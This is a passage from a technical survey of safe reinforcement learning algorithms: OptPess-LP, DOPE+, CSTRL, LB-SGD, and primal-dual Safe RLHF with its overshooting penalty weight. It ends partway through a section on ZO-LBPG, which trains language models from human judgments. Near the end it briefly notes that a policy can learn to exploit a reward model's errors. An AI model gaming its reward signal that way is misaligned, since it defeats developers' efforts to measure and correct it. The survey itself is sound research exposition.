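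## Finite problems with unknown dynamics: OptPess-LP and DOPE+

The trust-region methods estimate the next policy's safety cost but do not bound the estimate's error. A learner can compute such a bound if the problem has finitely many states and actions. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state, records what followed, and puts an error band around each unknown quantity. It then runs only policies whose cost stays within the safety limit even at the unfavourable end of the bands.

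There are S states, A actions and H steps in each episode. Each step has a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1, so J(π) and C(π) lie between 0 and H. The learner knows the limit d, a baseline policy π_0 and the baseline's cost C(π_0), but not the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. The baseline's margin Δ = d − C(π_0) must be positive.

### Regret

The usual measure of what learning costs in reward is *regret*, the total return lost over K episodes compared with running the best safe policy π* from the start:

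Regret(K) = Σ_k ( J(π*) − J(π_k) )

The bound for Revel used the average of such losses instead of the total. An unsafe policy can earn more than π*, so a learner that breaks the limit can have negative regret, but no term in the sum is negative when every policy is safe. If regret grows in proportion to √K, the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so a hundred times as many episodes cut it to a tenth.

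Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, studied an easier case in which the learner already knows the transition probabilities. Their example is a Mars rover whose dynamics are known but whose surroundings contain unknown hazards. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, overstates every unknown reward to draw the learner towards actions it has rarely tried, and every unknown cost to keep it away from policies it can't yet certify. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy meets the limit, and regret after T steps grows roughly like T^(3/4). They left open the problem that, early in training, the overstated costs can be so high that no policy can be certified.

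### OptPess-LP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, answered that question and also dropped the assumption of known transitions. Before each episode, their algorithm OptPess-LP does the following:

1. Estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes, separately for each state, action and step.
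2. Compute a width β = √( ln(16S²AHK/δ) / N ) for each of these combinations, where N is the number of visits so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true value lies within β of its estimate in every episode.
3. Raise each reward by a large multiple of β, and each cost by (1 + HS)β.
4. Compute the baseline's cost in the estimated model with the raised costs. If the result is not below the midpoint between C(π_0) and d, run the baseline.
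5. Otherwise, run the policy with the highest overstated return among all policies whose overstated cost is at most d.

The baseline is safe by assumption, so the learner can run it safely in step 4. It fails the test only because the learner has too little data.

Step 5 is a *linear programme*, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. A policy's return is linear in the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step, so the programme uses these probabilities as its unknowns. The return is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because an early choice changes which states the agent reaches later. The constraints include the rule that the probability of leaving a state equals the probability of having arrived there, and the policy can be calculated from the solution. There are about SAH unknowns, or a million for 1,000 states,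 10 actions and 100 steps.

### Errors in the transition estimates

If the learner knew the transitions, raising each cost by β would be enough. The factor HS is needed because a wrong transition estimate can make a dangerous policy look completely safe.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that leads onto a wet floor with probability 0.1, and that the wet floor then incurs a cost of 1 at each of the 20 remaining steps. The shortcut's expected cost is 2. In ten trials, the robot has about a 35% chance of never reaching the wet floor. If it never does, the estimated model gives reaching the wet floor a probability of zero. The predicted cost of the shortcut is then zero, however much the learner overstates the cost of standing on a wet floor.

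The learner must therefore add the allowance to the shortcut itself. Each of the S possible next states has an estimated probability that may be wrong by up to β, and the cost after any of them is at most H, so the error from one transition is at most HSβ. The *value difference lemma*, a standard identity, shows that the sum of these allowances along episodes of the estimated model is at least as large as the gap between estimated and true cost. The learner can compute this sum without knowing the true transitions.

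The resulting allowance is very large. Yu and colleagues use a simple test problem with three states, two actions and 30 steps. One action has zero reward and zero cost. The other has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the state. The cost limit is 18 and the baseline's cost is 15, so the baseline passes step 4 only when its total allowance falls below 1.5. With δ = 0.01 and exactly correct estimates, the formula requires more than 100 million episodes of the baseline before this happens.

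### What a small margin costs

Even after the baseline phase, the best safe policy π* may fail the test, because its overstated cost is higher than its true one. The learner can still run a mixture, choosing π* with probability p at the start of an episode and the baseline otherwise. Suppose the overstated cost of π* exceeds the limit by w. The baseline's overstated cost is at least Δ/2 below the limit, thanks to the midpoint rule, so the mixture passes if

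p = (Δ/2) / (w + Δ/2)

| Excess w | p with margin 3 | p with margin 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.015 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

Once w is small, halving the margin doubles the share of episodes in which the mixture uses the baseline. Using the baseline lowers an episode's return by at most H, so the loss is at most 2Hw/Δ.

OptPess-LP raises the rewards enough to make up for the loss instead of running this mixture, so the policy it selects always has an overstated return at least as high as the true return of π*. If that policy has a lower true return than π*, the estimates for the states and actions it visits must have been too high, and running it supplies the data that correct them. The error after n visits is proportional to 1/√n, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + ... + 1/√N is about 2√N, which leads to the √K in the regret.

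Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in all K episodes satisfies C(π_k) ≤ d and

Regret(K) = Õ( (H³/Δ) √(S³AK) + H⁵S³A / min(Δ, Δ²) )

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. Halving the margin doubles the first term. The second term covers the baseline phase and other start-up losses. It does not grow with K, but it quadruples when a margin that is already below 1 is halved.

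The learner therefore meets both parts of the objective in the long run, which few of the other methods do. Because it can mix policies, it can't get stuck as SafeOpt can. However, regret measures performance over the whole run, so the last policy could be worse than the average one.

### DOPE and DOPE+

Two later algorithms keep the same design and shrink the allowance for transition errors. Bura and colleagues published DOPE in 2022, and Yu and colleagues followed with DOPE+. The table gives the leading term of each regret bound:

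| Algorithm | Leading term |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (2021) | (H³/Δ) √(S³AK) |
| DOPE (2022) | (H³/Δ) √(S²AK) |
| DOPE+ (2024) | (H^2.5/Δ) √(S²AK) |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H^1.5 √(SAK) |

DOPE uses narrower confidence bands for less likely next states, because their probabilities can be estimated with less error. If a next state has true probability q, its estimate from N samples is typically off by about √(q/N). Adding √q over all S next states gives at most √S, whereas OptPess-LP uses the full width for every state, which gives S. With 100 states, the factor falls from 100 to 10.

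DOPE still sets its allowance as if the cost remaining after every step could be as high as H. Yu and colleagues observe that the cost can't vary that much at every step, because the whole episode costs at most H. The surprise at a step is the change in expected remaining cost once the next state is known. Bounding the variance of each of the H surprises separately by H² gives a total of H³. For DOPE+, Yu and colleagues use a law of total variance to show that the total is at most 2H², which shrinks the main part of the allowance by a factor of order √H. They also found a small flaw in DOPE and give a simple repair. DOPE's proof needs an allowance that never grows, but its allowance could grow when new data arrived.

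The lower bound comes from unconstrained problems, which count as constrained problems whose costs are all zero. DOPE+ matches this bound up to a factor of √S if the margin is a fixed fraction of H, but the bound gives no information about small margins. Pacchiano and colleagues show that in problems with a single state, a small margin forces some loss on every algorithm, but that loss does not grow with K. Neither result shows that the leading term must contain 1/Δ.

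DOPE and DOPE+ also let the linear programme choose the most favourable transition model inside the error band, which encourages exploration. This requires a separate unknown for each possible next state, so the problem with 1,000 states has a billion unknowns, compared with a million for OptPess-LP.

### The numerical test

Yu and colleagues ran DOPE and DOPE+ on the three-state problem five times each, with 200,000 episodes per run. The limit lets the learner use the restricted action at 18 of the 30 steps on average, so it has to learn to save that action for the state where it earns the most reward. DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither algorithm exceeded the limit.

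They measured regret only from the episode at which each linear programme first had a solution, so the plots leave out the baseline phase. This omission matters, because with the theorem's own constants that phase would not have ended. One term in the allowance of DOPE+ is at least

10⁴H²S² (ln(HSAK/δ))² / N

With the test's settings, this would add more than 190,000 to the cost of every step, even if all 200,000 episodes had visited the same state and action. The limit for a whole episode is 18. The runs must therefore have used far smaller allowances, so they compare the two designs fairly but provide no evidence about the certificate. For this problem, the theorem would require running the baseline for hundreds of billions of episodes, more than the older OptPess-LP needs. The better bound of DOPE+ becomes an advantage only in much longer runs.

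### Newer algorithms that start from a baseline

Work since 2025 has mostly extended the guarantee to other kinds of problem. Kitamura and colleagues replace the table of states with D numerical features, on which rewards, costs and transitions depend linearly. With high probability, their algorithm never violates the constraints, and the leading term of its regret grows like H⁴D^2.5 √K divided by the margin. This term does not depend on the number of states, so the method can in principle handle far larger problems if someone can find features that satisfy the linearity assumption.

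*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) lets the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, while the costs keep a fixed average. It also requires a known baseline with a positive margin, but it separates this *initial margin* from the largest margin that any policy achieves. In the three-state problem, the initial margin is 3. The learner doesn't know at the start that the policy that always does nothing has a margin of 18. If it discovered this, it could mix with that policy instead of its baseline and explore much faster.

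Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider several rewards at once, such as speed and energy use, and look for a safe policy that makes a chosen trade-off between them. Their algorithm, CSTRL, has no phase in which it runs only the baseline. For each candidate policy it computes the highest cost C⁺ that any model in the error bands allows. If C⁺ is above d, it draws lots at the start of the episode and runs the baseline with probability

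ψ = (C⁺ − d) / (C⁺ − C(π_0))

In the three-state problem the cost cannot exceed 30, so ψ = 12/15 = 0.8 before any data are collected. The expected cost is then at most 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 30 = 18, which equals the limit. CSTRL can therefore explore from the first episode, and every policy it runs satisfies the constraint with high probability.

The expected-cost limit permits this even though the system has a one-in-five chance of following an untried policy in the first episode. The regret-like bound is also weaker than that of OptPess-LP because it contains the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the leading term. CSTRL does solve the problem of the last policy, by averaging the visiting probabilities of all the policies it ran and returning one policy that is safe and close to the best.

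Li and colleagues also drop the assumption that the learner knows the baseline's cost. Their learner runs the baseline until the measured margin is clearly larger than the measurement error. According to their bound, this takes about 15,000 episodes in the three-state problem with δ = 0.01.

### Learning without a baseline

Suppose that one of two actions is harmless and the other does 1 unit of harm, that the limit on expected harm is 0.4, and that the learner doesn't know which action is which. Its first policy must take one of them with probability at least 0.5, and if that action is the harmful one, the policy breaks the limit. No algorithm can rule this out, even though a perfectly safe policy exists. Müller and colleagues likewise say that safety in every episode is "not possible by design" for their own method. Without a baseline policy known to be safe, researchers can only limit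 how much harm the learner does, and when.

OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, is given a cost below d that some policy achieves, but not the policy itself. It *understates* costs and relies for safety on the usual penalty weight of a primal-dual method and on a reserve that it subtracts from the limit. The reserve shrinks roughly like 1/√k with the episode number k. Each episode needs only dynamic programming, which takes much less computation than solving a linear programme. The regret has the same leading term as OptPess-LP's, and the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts.

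However, that total is the sum of C(π_k) − d over all episodes, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. The constant is also very large, because the proof allows violations until the reserve has fallen to half the margin. In the three-state problem, with a known safe cost of 15 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 19 billion episodes.

Müller and colleagues need no such prior knowledge and don't let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Their K^0.93 bound on the sum of positive excesses keeps the learner approximately safe in most episodes. To make most episodes strictly safe, the learner can aim for a limit that is lower by about K^(−0.035). After a million episodes, K^(−0.035) is still 0.62, and the bound permits about that share of episodes to be unsafe, ignoring constants. Methods based on linear programmes have a better theoretical bound on the sum, of order √K. Müller and colleagues accept the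 worse bound because primal-dual methods need less computation and most modern deep-learning methods for these problems are primal-dual.

All of these results except the √K bound for linear programmes assume that some policy is strictly below the limit. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also removes that assumption, so it covers the case in which even the safest policy only just meets the limit. If the costs have fixed averages, its algorithm's regret and sum of positive excesses are both of order √K.

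### Where the newest methods allow violations

Li and colleagues confine the violations to the start of training. A version of CSTRL first searches for its own baseline. One procedure chooses policies that lower a weighted sum of the safety costs, while another shifts the weights towards the constraint most at risk of being violated. This phase ends when the accumulated measured margins clearly exceed the possible error. The new baseline is a random draw from all the policies used so far. With high probability, every policy after this phase is safe, and the total violation, counted without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones, is at most H times the length of the phase.

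The length of the phase depends on the largest margin that any policy achieves. In the three-state problem, the main term of the bound is H⁴S²A/18², or 45,000 episodes before constants and logarithms. A learned baseline can be better than one supplied by an engineer. The safety requirement multiplies part of CSTRL's bound by (H/Δ)², which is 100 for the supplied baseline, with its margin of 3, and at most 4 × (30/18)², or about 11, for a learned one. An engineer who can tolerate some harm at the start, for instance in a padded laboratory, might therefore prefer a learned baseline.

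Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, allow violations throughout exploration. They require every action to have an expected cost below a threshold, and they also forbid actions that can lead to a state with no safe action left. Their algorithm, SVAE, assumes only that a safe policy exists from the start state. Unlike OptPess-LP, which treats a policy as unsafe until the data show otherwise, SVAE treats an action as safe by default, so it tries each unsafe action often enough to rule it out. The sum of the positive excesses over the threshold grows like √K in general, but only with powers of log K if every action that exceeds the threshold does so by at least some fixed gap.

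The time the learner needs to rule out an action depends on why the action is unsafe. If its expected cost exceeds the threshold by 0.1, the learner needs about 1/0.1² = 100 trials, up to constants and logarithms. If the action has a low immediate cost but leads to a dead end once in 10,000 attempts, the learner has to take it about 10,000 times to see the dead end once, and then has to establish that no action there is safe.

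Zuo and colleagues also show that safety rules can make the rest of learning easier. If the rules exclude all actions with random consequences, the returns of the remaining policies vary less, and the learner needs fewer episodes to compare them. When the safe policies have deterministic returns, regret on a fixed problem grows only with powers of log K. Their lower bound shows that even then, for some problems, every algorithm loses reward while it learns which actions are unsafe.

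## Staying inside the boundary with a log barrier: LB-SGD

OptPess-LP and DOPE+ keep every policy safe, but they need a table of all states and actions. CPO can train neural networks, but its bound allows each policy to exceed the limit. LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent) also follows estimated gradients, and it limits each update to half of the policy's remaining safety margin. Usmanova, As and colleagues developed it for optimizing functions in general in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Ni and Kamgarpour later proved guarantees for it in constrained Markov decision processes.

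### A push that grows near the limit

LB-SGD maximises the return plus a *log barrier*:

B(π) = J(π) + η Σ_i log(margin_i)

Here margin_i is the policy's margin for constraint i, and η is a small positive number that the engineer chooses. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin shrinks to zero. The gradient is

∇B = ∇J + η Σ_i ∇margin_i / margin_i

LB-SGD divides each constraint's gradient by its margin, so the push away from a limit gets stronger as the policy approaches it.

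The earlier choice between a safe and a risky action makes a simple example. The learner takes the risky action with probability p, which gives a return of p and a safety cost of 0.4p, and the limit is 0.2. With η = 0.01, the gradient is 1 − 0.004/margin:

| p | Margin | Push from the barrier | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.48 | 0.008 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
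| 0.49 | 0.004 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.499 | 0.0004 | −10 | −9 |

The learner therefore settles at p = 0.49, although the best safe policy has p = 0.5. In this example, the lost return is exactly η. A smaller η brings the learner closer to the best policy, but the push then increases more abruptly near the boundary. With η = 0.001, the push is only 0.1 at p = 0.49 and reaches 1 at p = 0.499.

*CSPO* (2026) says that the barrier in an earlier method, IPO (Interior-point Policy Optimization), prevents policies from crossing the limit because the barrier's value diverges there. That would be true if the policy moved continuously, but each update moves it by a discrete step, which can carry it past the limit. For example, a learner at p = 0.48 with a gradient of 0.5 and a fixed step size of 0.1 lands at p = 0.53, where the safety cost is 0.212. The margin is now negative, so the barrier term changes sign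 and the gradient formula gives 1.33, which would send the learner further over the limit.

### How long a step can be

LB-SGD prevents such jumps by choosing a new step length at every update. It uses the slope and the curvature of the margin. Let β be the rate at which the margin changes in the direction of the step, ignoring the sign, and let M be the most that this slope can change per unit of distance. A step of length s then reduces the margin by at most

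βs + ½Ms²

Usmanova and colleagues require this loss to be no more than half the margin. Solving the quadratic inequality gives the longest permitted step, margin/(β + √(β² + M·margin)). The square root is at most β + √(M·margin), so a slightly shorter step is also safe:

s = margin / ( √(M·margin) + 2β )

With M = 4 and β = 1, the rule gives these steps:

| Margin | Step length | Loss from slope | Loss from curvature | Total loss | Half the margin |
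|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.014 | 0.097 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.00004 | 0.0046 | 0.005 |

Neither step uses more than half the margin. If there are several constraints, LB-SGD computes a length for each and takes the shortest.

SafeOpt's certified steps, and an earlier barrier method by some of the same researchers, use a single Lipschitz constant for every direction. The newer rule uses the slope in the direction of the actual step, so a policy can move quickly along the limit. At a margin of 0.01, the rule allows a step with β = 0 to be 0.05 long, eleven times as long as the step in the table. But the rule doesn't use the slope's sign, so it also shortens steps that lead away from the limit, which need less caution.

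A further limit on the step stops the policy from overshooting the peak of B. The gradient's multiplier may be at most 1/M_B, where

M_B = M + Σ_i ( 10Mη/margin_i + 8ηβ_i²/margin_i² )

For one constraint with the values above, η = 0.01 and a gradient of length 1, this allows a step of 0.145 at a margin of 0.25, so the stricter half-margin rule sets the step length. At a margin of 0.01, it allows a step of only 0.0012, about a quarter of what the half-margin rule allows.

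### Working with estimates

The margins and slopes are unknown, so LB-SGD runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates both. It estimates the gradients with a standard policy-gradient formula, which combines each recorded reward or cost with the effect of the weights on the probabilities of the actions up to that point. The step rule then uses a lower confidence bound on the margin and an upper confidence bound on the slope. These bounds also allow for the small error from cutting off episodes after a fixed number of steps.

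LB-SGD collects all these episodes with the current policy and runs no separate trial policies, so a guarantee for the sequence π_0, ..., π_m covers every policy it executes.

The safety proof is by induction. If π_i has a positive margin and the confidence bounds hold, π_{i+1} keeps at least half of that margin, so it is also safe. With k constraints and a failure probability of δ′ for each check, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − kmδ′.

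Ten updates that each halved the margin, the most allowed, could still shrink it from 0.25 to 0.0002, and the learner would then have to take tiny steps based on very precise measurements. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore also prove that the margins stay above a fixed fraction of η. Once the smallest margin is far enough below η, the barrier dominates the gradient, and the next update can't reduce the product of the small margins. The proven fraction depends heavily on the number of constraints. For a discount factor of 0.7 and other constants equal to 1, the floor is about η/100 with one constraint and η/27,000 with two.

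### Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem

With high probability, every policy in the run satisfies all the constraints, and the last policy is close to the best safe one. The shortfall J(π*) − J(π_m) is at most the sum of four terms, up to constants:

- √ε_bias, where ε_bias measures how badly the policy class represents the improvements it needs.
- η/μ, where μ measures how strongly the weights influence the action probabilities.
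- η ln(1/η), a cost of using the barrier.
- The baseline's own shortfall multiplied by exp(−aμη²m), where a is a constant. This term disappears as the number of updates m grows.

The result covers both parts of the objective, up to these errors. Unlike a regret bound, it applies to the last policy, but it depends on several assumptions.

As with OptPess-LP, the learner must start from a baseline with a positive margin, here for every constraint.

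Wherever the policy is close to one or more limits, some change of the weights must also improve all the nearly violated constraints at once, at a rate of at least ℓ. Otherwise the barrier can drive the policy into a corner of the safe region. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example with two weights, x and y, in which the goal is to make y as low as possible. In one version, the margins are y³ + x and y³ − 2x, so the safe region narrows to a point at the origin, where improving one margin worsens the other. At the peak of B, the margins are then 162η³ and 324η³. For η = 0.01 these are 0.00016 and 0.00032, far below η.

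Without this assumption, Ni and Kamgarpour can guarantee safety only with batches that grow like e^(4/η), or about 10¹⁷ episodes per update for η = 0.1. The assumption can fail even with only one constraint, although they call it trivial in that case. If the margin levels off close to the limit, as it does at a local peak, no direction improves it fast enough.

A gradient method can stop at a poor local maximum, and for general functions Usmanova and colleagues guarantee only a point where the gradient is nearly zero. Ni and Kamgarpour rule out poor stopping points with their remaining assumptions, that the policy class is rich enough to keep ε_bias small and that μ stays above zero. A small barrier gradient then implies that the return is close to optimal.

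A *softmax* table, with one weight for every action in every state, is rich enough to make ε_bias zero. But Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax policies violate the assumption on μ as they become deterministic. For example, if a single weight sets the probability p of one of two actions, its influence is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest restricting the weights to a bounded range. The policy then always keeps some randomness, which may lower its return if the best safe policy is deterministic in most states.

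### The price in episodes

LB-SGD needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, to finish within ε of the best return, apart from the error due to the policy class.

Each batch needs about 1/ε⁴ episodes. The barrier parameter η must be about as small as ε, so the learner may have to work at margins of that size. At such a margin, an error e in the measurement changes the barrier's part of the gradient by about ηe/margin², or e/ε. Near the end of training the gradient itself is only about ε, so the margin must be accurate to within about ε². The error of an average shrinks like one over the square root of the number of episodes, so that accuracy requires about 1/ε⁴ of them.

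The other source is the number of updates. Steps are short near the limit, and each update is guaranteed to close only a share of the remaining gap proportional to ε². This requires about 1/ε² updates, which gives 1/ε⁶ in total.

Ni and Kamgarpour compare this rate with those of other policy-gradient methods:

| Method | Episodes needed | Increase when ε is halved | Guarantee on the constraints |
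|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | 1/ε² | 4 times | Average violation at most about ε |
| C-NPG-PDA | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times | No violation on average |
| LB-SGD | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | Every policy safe, with high probability |
| RPG-PD | 1/ε¹⁴ | 16,384 times | Last policy safe |

NPG-PD and RPG-PD also need a simulator that can start from any state. C-NPG-PDA is the closest comparison, because it needs no simulator and makes similar assumptions about the policy class. Apart from constants, LB-SGD needs 100 times as many episodes as C-NPG-PDA for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 times as many for ε = 0.01.

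Ni and Kamgarpour attribute this difference to safe exploration, but they also say that it may come from their algorithm or its analysis. Nobody has shown that the difference is unavoidable for always-safe methods. The entry for RPG-PD gives a reason to doubt that safety explains it, since RPG-PD has a weaker guarantee on the constraints than LB-SGD but a far higher exponent. Chen and colleagues obtain the same leading term as LB-SGD for a method that also keeps its trial policies safe.

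The table leaves out enormous constants. For one constraint, the bound for LB-SGD contains the factor 1/(ℓ⁶(1 − γ)²²), which is 10²² for γ = 0.9 and ℓ = 1. Each additional constraint multiplies this factor by 10¹². The theorem therefore shows how the bound grows, but an engineer can't use it to plan a training run.

### Constants that have to be right

The safety guarantee depends on M, which the learner must know before it takes a step. Ni and Kamgarpour derive a value from the policy class:

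M = (M_g² + M_h) / (1 − γ)²

where M_g and M_h bound the first and second derivatives of the logarithm of an action's probability. They take both to be 1 for softmax policies, which makes M about 22 for γ = 0.7 and 20,000 for γ = 0.99. With M = 20,000, the step at a margin of 0.25 and a slope of 1 shrinks from 0.083 to 0.0034.

Because the rule uses only half the margin, it stays safe if the guessed M is as low as half the true value, provided the margin and slope are exact. With a lower guess, the policy can cross the limit. Suppose the true value is 4, the guess is 1, and the policy moves along the limit with a margin of 0.25 and β = 0. The rule allows a step of 0.5, but the curvature reduces the margin by 0.5, which puts the policy 0.25 over the limit.

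For other policy classes, Ni and Kamgarpour propose estimating M from recorded episodes, and they used this estimate in their experiment even though they knew the constants for softmax. The estimate describes the average curvature at the current policy, but the proof requires an upper bound along the whole step. An estimated M therefore does not certify that the step is safe unless the learner adds a margin for both differences.

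A bad choice of η does less harm, because if η is too large, the policies stay further inside the limits and earn less reward. The theorem requires η to be no larger than the distance from the limits at which the improving direction is guaranteed to exist, which Ni and Kamgarpour say is generally infeasible to calculate.

The required batch size depends on ℓ, which is also unknown. If the batches are too small but the confidence bounds are valid, the lower bound on the margin reaches zero and so does the step. Training then stalls without becoming unsafe. Bounds that are too narrow are dangerous because they make the learner overestimate its margin.

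### A small grid

Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a 6-by-6 grid. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise in a random one. It earns 1 per step once it reaches the goal. There are two groups of forbidden squares. Each visit to a forbidden square has a cost of 10, and the expected discounted total cost for each group is limited to 2. They set the discount factor to 0.7 and η to 0.01, and used 3,000 episodes per update because smaller batches gave unreliable gradients near the limits.

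Ni and Kamgarpour compared LB-SGD with RPG-PD and with IPO at fixed step sizes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. All three methods stayed within the limits in the plots, which show the median and middle 80% of ten runs. After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the limit and RPG-PD about 0.5. They conclude that LB-SGD uses samples more efficiently, but its batches were almost four times as large as the 800 episodes they report for RPG-PD.

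IPO learned faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the best return. However, Ni and Kamgarpour had to choose IPO's step sizes by hand, and they warn that larger ones can lead to unsafe policies. LB-SGD avoids this trial-and-error search, which could itself cause violations on a real machine.

The experiment doesn't confirm the certificate, because the runs must have used much narrower confidence bounds than Hoeffding's inequality gives. An episode's discounted cost can be as high as 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33. With 3,000 episodes, the inequality therefore requires an error allowance of 0.74 on the estimated margin for a single check at 95% confidence, and 1.5 if all checks over 4,000 updates must hold together. A policy only 0.02 from the limit could not pass with either allowance. Reducing the allowance from 1.5 to 0.02 would take about 17 million episodes per update.

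Ni and Kamgarpour also report that all three methods may occasionally take a bad step and produce a policy that breaks a limit. Their remedy is to go back to an earlier policy, collect more episodes and take a smaller step. This helps later policies but doesn't undo the violation. The plots might not show a rare violation, because they leave out the most extreme runs.

### Larger problems

LB-SGD needs little computation per update. Usmanova and colleagues compared it with Gaussian-process methods on standard test functions. On a problem with four variables, it took 0.8 seconds, while a faster variant of SafeOpt took 213 seconds. On another with 20 variables, it took 2.7 seconds, while LineBO, which searches along one line at a time, took 1,038 seconds. LineBO also tended to get stuck at the safety boundary, where few directions were both safe and improved the objective. LB-SGD is faster,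 but it may find only a local optimum on such functions.

Usmanova and colleagues then used LB-SGD to train policies with about 588,400 weights in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The learner received only camera images, so it first learned a model of the environment and estimated returns and costs from simulated episodes. To obtain a safe baseline, they trained each robot on an easier version of the task with a larger goal area. They confirmed that the resulting policy was also safe, though not very successful, on the harder version.

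With all three robots, LB-SGD stayed within the cost limit after the switch to the harder task. A penalty method started from an equally safe policy, but its costs rose rapidly because it had to learn a new penalty weight. The penalty method eventually reached a slightly higher return than LB-SGD, which explored less. CPO still exceeded the limit on every task after 10 million steps (100 million for the most complex robot).

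These results go well beyond what the method's theory covers. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the learned model bias the estimates, which violates the assumptions of the safety proof. If the model underestimated the danger of an obstacle, the margin would look larger than it is, and the step rule would allow steps that are too long.

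## Training a language model under harmlessness constraints: ZO-LBPG

LB-SGD needs a numerical reward and cost for every episode. Conversations don't come with such numbers, so developers of language models derive them from people's judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model is the policy, a prompt is the state and an answer is the action. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to score answers so that a person prefers the first with probability

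σ(r_1 − r_2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_1 − r_2))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. With a single ranking, annotators have no good rule for choosing when the two conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. The annotators also labelled every answer safe or unsafe, after checking it against 14 categories of harm. These labels are necessary because rankings give information only about differences in cost. If the cost model added 10 to every answer's cost, it would predict the same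 rankings, but the same limit on cost would be stricter. With the labels, the model learns to put zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

Dai and colleagues first require that no answer the model could give has a cost above zero. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead, which turns the task into a CMDP. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful afterwards. In each round, crowdworkers rated answers from the model being trained, so people saw the output of its intermediate policies.

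*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe-RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. The intermediate policies have no such guarantee either, and the training method makes violations likely.

### Why the penalty weight overshoots

Safe-RLHF uses a primal-dual method. It maximises

J(π) − λ( C(π) − d )

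where λ is the penalty weight. After each policy update, the method raises λ if the safety cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under the limit.

The earlier choice between a safe and a risky action shows what happens. Let p be the probability that a model answers a borderline request instead of refusing it. The return is p, the safety cost is 0.4p and the limit is 0.2, so the best safe policy has p = 0.5. Each update consists of two steps:

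p ← p + 0.1(1 − 0.4λ)

λ ← max(0, λ + 5(0.4p − 0.2))

Starting from p = 0 and λ = 0, the run goes as follows:

| Update | p | Safety cost | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 22 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0 |

At p = 0.5, the policy should stop, but λ is still zero because no violation has occurred. It starts to grow only after the policy has crossed the limit. It reaches 2.5, where reward and penalty balance, at about update 10, when p is already 0.85, and keeps growing until the policy is back under the limit. By then λ is twice as large as it should be, so it drives the policy far into the safe region. The cycle then repeats, with the policy over the limit for 11 of every 22 updates.

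Over a full cycle, λ returns to roughly its old value. Its total change is proportional to the sum of the excesses C(π) − d, so this sum must be close to zero. The policies therefore meet the limit on average, even though half of them exceed it. Adjusting λ four times as fast would halve the overshoot but not remove it.

### Learning from judgments alone

Chen and colleagues use the log barrier from LB-SGD to try to keep every policy safe. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG (Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient), sets each limit as a minimum average harmlessness score, and the margin is how far the policy's average is above that minimum. The barrier pushes the policy away from the limit with a strength that depends on the margin, so it acts before a violation. ZO-LBPG works directly from people's yes-or-no judgments instead of a reward model, because a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's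 errors.

One update has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of answers with the current policy. Ask several evaluators whether each answer is acceptable under each limit, and estimate the margins.
2. For some of these answers, change the policy's weights slightly in a random direction and generate a second answer to the same prompt. Ask evaluators which of the two is more helpful and which is more harmless.
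3. Combine the results into an estimate of the barrier's gradient.
4. Move the policy along it by a step that the measured margins can certify.

The policies in the second step are trial policies, and Chen and colleagues require them to be safe too because people read their answers.

### Turning votes into margins

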